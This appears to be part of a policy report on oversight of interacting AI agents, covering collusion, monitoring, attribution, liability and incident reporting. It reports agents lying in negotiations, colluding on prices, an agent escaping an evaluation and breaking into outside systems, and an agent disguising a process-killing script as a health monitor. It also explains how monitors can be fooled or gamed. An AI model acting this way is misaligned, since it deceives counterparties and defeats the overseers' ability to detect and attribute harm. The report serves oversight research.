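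Shaping can also help both sides. In a game where two hunters do best by going after a stag together, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each because most settled for hunting hares alone. With a shaper, both averaged 3.96. The outcome depends on what the shaper's owner rewards. The experiment used one small model limited to single-word moves, so it does not show how well a large model could shape another through conversation. Most purchasing agents do not retrain after each negotiation, but a developer that trains its model on records of past negotiations would expose it to the same kind of influence.

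A rival can shape an agent's behavior without retraining it, because language models adapt to what they read in their context. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, much simpler than chatbots, to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and play the best response to it. A second agent, trained only against one of these models, learned to extort it by exploiting its ability to adapt, which would normally be an advantage.

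The researchers then trained two of the extorters against each other. Press and Dyson's fixed extorters would have been stuck with a payoff of 1 each, but these agents could still learn. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and over time both did. Agents also learned to cooperate when half their training games were against other learners and half were against a wide range of fixed strategies. They ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner, or when the researchers told them who their opponent was.

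Weis and colleagues present this as a promising way to train self-interested agents to cooperate. Such cooperation could reduce broken deals between a buyer and a seller, but it could also lead two sellers to charge buyers high prices.

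## What overseers can see, stop and attribute

A penalty can make honesty the better choice for a seller, but only if someone notices the manipulation and can show who was responsible. Most checks on AI agents deal with a single agent that has a single owner. They work less well when harm comes from interactions between agents, and worst when those agents belong to rivals.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

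Suppose the chair-buying firm allows 8,000 dollars a month for furniture and runs two purchasing agents. Tests show that neither ever spends more than 8,000 a month, whatever anyone writes to it, but together they can still spend 16,000. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves the general point by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system. The paper treats a group of agents as one bigger agent, so it makes sense to test the whole group, but the group is hard to verify for the same reasons a single agent is.

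*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, distinguishes four cases by how the interaction between agents contributes to a failure. The failure may be just as bad without the interaction, become worse because of it, happen only because of it, or concern something that exists only between several principals, such as keeping one bidder's offer secret from another. Researchers can separate the first two cases by running the same attack on a single agent. Price collusion has no single-agent version, so they have to keep the whole market and change one relation in it, as Keppo and colleagues did when they hid a seller's past prices from its rival. The survey finds that many evaluations show a failure without isolating what the interaction added.

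A test of the whole system needs a mixture of models, because results for each model alone do not predict how the mixture will behave. In the four-seller markets described earlier, Gemini and Claude together kept prices high, while one seller of each model brought them close to the competitive level. Four models can fill the four seller roles in 35 different combinations. Ten models can fill them in 715, and running each combination 20 times would take 14,300 runs, without any variation in the prompts.

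The test also needs participants that are trying to cause harm, including some that behave well until misbehaving benefits them, and it has to run for a long time. If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 rounds, a run of 300 rounds has only a 26% chance of showing it, and a run of 3,000 has a 95% chance. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes one of the longer tests, in which agents spent two weeks in a live laboratory while twenty AI researchers looked for weaknesses. Such a test can show that weaknesses exist, but according to the paper, showing that a system is robust takes much more evidence.

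*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends starting with a few agents and a limited range of actions, then adding more as confidence grows. It also recommends that testers break things on purpose, for example by taking a helper offline or corrupting its output, and check whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. To explain the result, testers need a record of every exchange, but *SoK* reports that existing records rarely allow anyone to diagnose the cause of a failure. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether records are good enough by asking reviewers to use them to reconstruct what happened in finished jobs and where someone could have stepped in.

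A firm can do all this with its own agents, but it can't test seller A's agent in advance. It can only build a stand-in, and seller A may change the real agent's prompt the following week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes deliberate attack testing as particularly difficult with several agents and calls for a mix of theory, simulation, attacks and field tests. There may still be some time to develop these methods. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberately connected agents were rare. Walmart already uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

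### Who holds the evidence

Once agents are in use, overseers depend on the traces manipulation leaves. The table describes the case where every owner keeps full logs, but many will not.

| Form | Trace it leaves | Who holds the record | Earliest point to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction inside a page, file or message, followed by an action the principal did not request | The target's owner has the text as read; the attacker's owner knows why it is there | When the text enters the target's context |
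| Self-copying message | The same text or request in the messages and files of several agents | Each owner has its own agents' files; a shared platform may have the messages | When an agent first tries to save or forward it |
| Jailbreak by another model | Repeated, reworded requests, then an answer the model normally refuses | Both owners have the conversation; only the attacker's owner has its plans and failed attempts elsewhere | During the conversation, before the answer goes out |
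| Slanted information | A comment or change of format, then an unusual decision | The target's owner has the edited version; the data supplier may have the original | When the data arrive, or when a decision crosses a preset limit |
| Insistent persuasion | One agent that never changes its position while the others move towards it | Whoever hosts the discussion | After a few rounds, before the group decides |
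| Collusion | High prices that rivals do not undercut, and sometimes messages or plans | Prices may be public; each seller has its own agent's prompt and plans | Before release, by simulating the market with the seller's prompt |
| Sabotage | Disabled accounts, stopped programs, files under false names | The owner of the shared machine | When someone grants the permissions |

Many of these records are split between owners, and neither side has all of them. If seller A's agent says two other customers are interested, the buying firm has a record of the claim, but only seller A knows whether those customers exist. If the agent planned the lie in its written reasoning, that is also in seller A's logs. The buying firm can see that it paid a fifth more than usual, but the records that explain why are with seller A. A marketplace that carries the messages would have the whole conversation but neither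 agent's reasoning.

An incident in July 2026 shows how a split record can hinder attribution. During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. It had evidence of the break-in but learned who owned the agent only because OpenAI came forward on 21 July. A firm that had gained from the intrusion would have had less reason to come forward.

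Agents can also leave false traces. In the fight over a shared server, some agents disguised their programs as another agent's, and an Opus 4.8 agent made a script that killed other programs look like a health monitor. Anthropic could attribute these acts because it controlled every machine and could read every agent's reasoning. An investigator with access only to the shared server might have blamed the wrong agent. Because the agents had administrator rights, logs would be more useful if they were kept somewhere the agents could not write to.

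### One true alarm in 120

An overseer with complete records still has to find the attacks in them. Paul and Nandy's anomaly detector caught 84% of cascading attempts. Suppose a detector catches 84% of all attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal messages, and one message in 10,000 is an attack. In a million messages, it would catch 84 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 normal messages, so only about one in 120 alarms would be real.

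In general, if c is the share of attacks caught, f the share of normal messages wrongly flagged and b the share of messages that are attacks, the share of alarms that are true is

cb / (cb + f(1 − b)).

| Attacks caught | Normal messages flagged | Attacks among all messages | True alarms per million messages | False alarms per million messages | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
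| 84% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 84 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 84% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 84 | 1,000 | 7.7% |
| 84% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 84 | 100 | 46% |
| 84% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 8,400 | 9,900 | 46% |

Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all alarms come from normal messages. Reducing false alarms would raise it a lot, as would using the detector on messages that are more likely to be attacks, such as a first contact from an unknown seller.

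If a person needs two minutes to check an alarm, a million messages create 336 hours of work, or four hours for each real attack found. A market with a million messages a day would need 42 people working eight-hour days. The agents would keep acting while these people checked the alarms. The programs that flooded a job queue in one of Anthropic's experiments sent requests 30 times a second, enough for one such program to cause a false alarm about every three seconds. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for each true one will probably also start to dismiss alarms.

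People can therefore review only a small part of what agents do. A firm that makes 50 payments a week can have someone approve each one, along with any changes to permissions and persistent instruction files. A program can automatically hold other suspicious actions if holding them does little harm. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills to judge the rest. Reviewing payments would stop a transfer to a fraudster, but it would not reveal that seller A had talked the price up unless the reviewer also compared the order with other offers.

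### AI systems as overseers

The obvious way to keep up with agents is to have another AI system watch them. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises always including a monitor agent that reads all messages between agents and can halt the system. This requires someone who can see all the messages and stop all the agents, so a firm can monitor its own agents this way but not its suppliers' agents.

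A monitor also has to read text written by the agents it watches, which exposes it to the same attacks. Seller A could address an instruction to the monitor as easily as to the buyer's agent. If the monitor can halt the system, a seller that can't win the order could send something alarming enough to stop the purchase. The monitor is safer if it has no tools and returns only a score, and a conventional program decides what happens at each score. An attacker can still try to influence the score, and an old or cheap monitor will be easier to fool than the newest model.

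A monitor that shares the agent's blind spots adds little, which is a problem because firms may be tempted to use one model for both roles. Suppose a second, equally accurate detector checks every alarm from the detector in the example. If the two make independent errors, about 71 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 41% of the alarms that reach a person are true. But the pair misses 29 attacks, while the first detector alone misses 16. If the second detector makes exactly the same errors as the first, it confirms all 10,083 alarms and doesn't help the reviewer.

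Reid and colleagues warn of a general problem they call false consensus, in which AI judges may make the same errors as the system they evaluate, or may be sycophantic and go easy on its work. Using a judge model from another company should reduce shared errors, but companies train their models on much the same text, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A firm can measure the overlap by planting known attacks and counting how many get past both models.

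Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its messages. This reasoning does not always match what the agent does next, but Reid and colleagues consider it one of the best available ways to detect misalignment. If developers reward agents for reasoning that the monitor scores highly, the agents may learn to write whatever scores highly. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the monitor's scores out of training. They also suggest having a program paraphrase messages between agents, which removes many but not all hidden signals. Neither measure helps with a rival's agent, whose training and reasoning the monitor's owner cannot inspect.

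### High prices without an agreement

Even a perfect record of two sellers' behaviour may not show that anyone broke the law. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms that restrict competition. A seller that watches its rival's public prices and decides alone to match them breaks neither rule. The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues did nothing more than this. A court would also struggle to write an order against such matching, because a seller forbidden to look at a rival's price could not deliberately undercut it.

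Regulators can act when competitors share software that coordinates their prices. In March 2024, two US agencies told a court that hotel companies cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law, and the Justice Department has accused the software company RealPage of helping landlords align their rents. An agreement between agents would also be easier for regulators to act against if the agents settled on a minimum price in a private channel, as Anthropic's agents did, because there would be a written text to examine. The court would then have to decide whether the sellers had made an agreement that neither knew about.

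Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, expect firms to give their agents innocent instructions such as "maximize revenue". They ran two Gemini agents that chose how much of two products to make. The agents divided the market completely after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but only partly, and after five rounds, when it was about dominating the competition. The test is weak evidence of harm to customers because it ran for only ten rounds per prompt and specialisation can be efficient. But the result agrees with that of Fish and colleagues, who changed prices considerably with a few harmless-looking lines in a prompt.

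Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose their pricing prompts and test them in simulations before using them. Publishing the prompts could backfire, because a seller that can read a rival's instructions can more easily coordinate with the rival's agent or attack it. Disclosing them only to a regulator would avoid this.

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, two researchers at Brazil's competition authority, write that current competition law has difficulty dealing with purely automated collusion, and propose that authorities use simulated markets to find the conditions that produce it. In their simulations, the competitive price was 6 and the cartel price was 8. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash or the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 settled above the competitive price without exchanging messages. Results differed between English and Portuguese, so an authority would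 have to test a firm's actual prompt in its original language. Even then, the simulation would show only that the prompt can lead to high prices, and the firm could reply that its real prices had another cause.

### When one firm's agent corrupts another's

If an employee of seller A writes a hidden instruction into the catalogue, seller A is responsible, much as it would be for any other fraud. It is harder to say who is responsible if seller A's agent wrote the instruction unasked because it had been told to maximise sales.

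Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the doctrine applies only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong). An AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit one. Courts could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, but the institute argues that this may obscure important differences between people and AI systems. It would prefer that courts reason about AI systems in their own right.

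The agent's behaviour also depends on the company that trained the model and the firm that instructed it, and each can blame the other. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that US courts have set few precedents on who is liable. The buying firm may share the blame if it gave its agent a payment card without a limit. If a fraudster's product review corrupts seller A's agent, and that agent then corrupts the buyer's agent, seller A may be both a victim and the apparent attacker.

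US politicians made several proposals in autumn 2026:

- Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced a bill under which both the operators and the developers of agents would be liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports. This would suit the sabotage of a server better than a misleading sales message.
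- Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three bills on frontier AI now before Congress, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

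None of these is law. The SAFE draft matters most for agents with rival owners, because the buyer is a third party to seller A's contract with its AI developer. Much would depend on the word "unintended". If seller A told its agent to lie, the lie was intended, and seller A seems the natural defendant. If seller A said only "maximise profit" and the agent chose to lie, seller A and the developer would probably dispute whose intention counts. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make such disputes matter less by treating frontier models as products and allowing joint and several liability. The victim could then recover the full amount from any responsible party, and the parties would divide it among themselves. The bill exempts the original developer if someone else has substantially altered the model, so developers could try to avoid liability by arguing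 that this had happened.

Opponents of new rules, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, say that existing liability law would work better. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which the law protects companies from liability in return for measures such as outside audits. That might make companies more open about failures, but it would leave victims without compensation.

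Any form of liability depends on victims finding out. Suppose seller A gains $1,000 from each manipulated sale and the buyer can prove the manipulation one time in ten. If the court awards the buyer its $1,000 loss, seller A pays $100 per sale on average and keeps $900. Damages would have to be ten times the loss to remove the profit. US antitrust law triples damages, which is enough only if victims win at least a third of the time. None of the bills, as these accounts describe them, would make it illegal for sellers to keep prices high without an agreement.

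The EU is not clearly better prepared. The AI Act prohibits deceptive AI techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it is unclear whether misleading a person's agent counts. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not to ordinary purchasing or retail pricing. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in April The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported that Parliament and Council broadly agreed on delaying them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate product liability law treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that overpaid for chairs could not use it.

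### Agent identity and shared records

Both detection and liability would be easier if every agent carried a verified identity linked to a responsible owner. Hugging Face would then have had a better chance of knowing immediately whose agent had broken in. A verified identity would also let an agent build a reputation. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose", and Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal do not work on agents, so any deterrent has to reach the owner.

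The argument against relying on identity is that it establishes who sent a message but not whether the content is honest. The comment that misled the Google maintainers' agent came from a genuine, trusted account. A dishonest seller can also escape a bad reputation by registering a new company. Making registration expensive would prevent this, but it would keep out honest newcomers too. An identity can be risky if it reveals too much. If a seller can see which model a buyer's agent runs on, it can choose an attack that has already worked on that model, so the identity should name the agent's owner but not the model.

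Shared records would deal with the problem of evidence being split between firms. In one design, each firm would send a neutral party a cryptographic hash of its agent's log after every exchange. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text but does not reveal the text. In a dispute, both firms would hand over their logs, and the neutral party could check whether either had edited its log. Firms can also share patterns instead of raw data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection this way without sharing customer data.

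A hash can't show that a log was complete or true when the firm submitted it. Someone also has to run the system, and rivals have to agree to join. Reid and colleagues distinguish markets with common rules, where a contract can require this, from the open internet, where no one can require it. Sellers might welcome shared records because a common store of prices and plans would help them collude. The neutral party should therefore keep the contents sealed unless there is a dispute.

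### Incident reports and resident evaluators

Incident reporting lets firms protect themselves by learning from incidents at other firms, which matters most for attacks that each firm rarely sees. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, a White House task force declared on 9 October that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists mandatory reporting and civil penalties among the SAFE AI Act's provisions, and describes the act as a minimum that states may exceed. A draft from June would instead override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future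 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

These rules mainly concern the developers of the most powerful models, but an ordinary firm is likely to be the first to notice a manipulated purchase. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly capture dramatic failures and miss the subtle ones that companies discover internally. Strict rules could make this worse, because a company that expects a lawsuit after every report has a reason not to look closely. Attackers can also use reports to learn what works. Aviation has long encouraged confidential reports of near misses by limiting the penalties for those who file them, and a similar scheme might suit failed attempts at manipulation.

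Evaluators inside AI laboratories can see models before release and read records that the companies would not publish. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in the companies, while the two rival bills that Hashim and colleagues describe rely on independent organisations. The White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected that the laboratories' voluntary transparency commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and called for mandatory, independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But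 evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its views, whoever employs them, and the government may struggle to hire enough qualified people.

Evaluators inside a laboratory are also poorly placed to test for manipulation between rivals. They can test how one company's models treat each other, but a real market mixes models from several companies with prompts that the laboratories' customers wrote. Five laboratories make ten possible pairs, and testing any pair properly would require two competitors to let evaluators run their unreleased models together. Any firm can run open-weight models on its own computers, where evaluators at the laboratory that made them can't observe them. A marketplace or a competition authority could test the mix of models and prompts that sellers actually use, if the law let it see the prompts.
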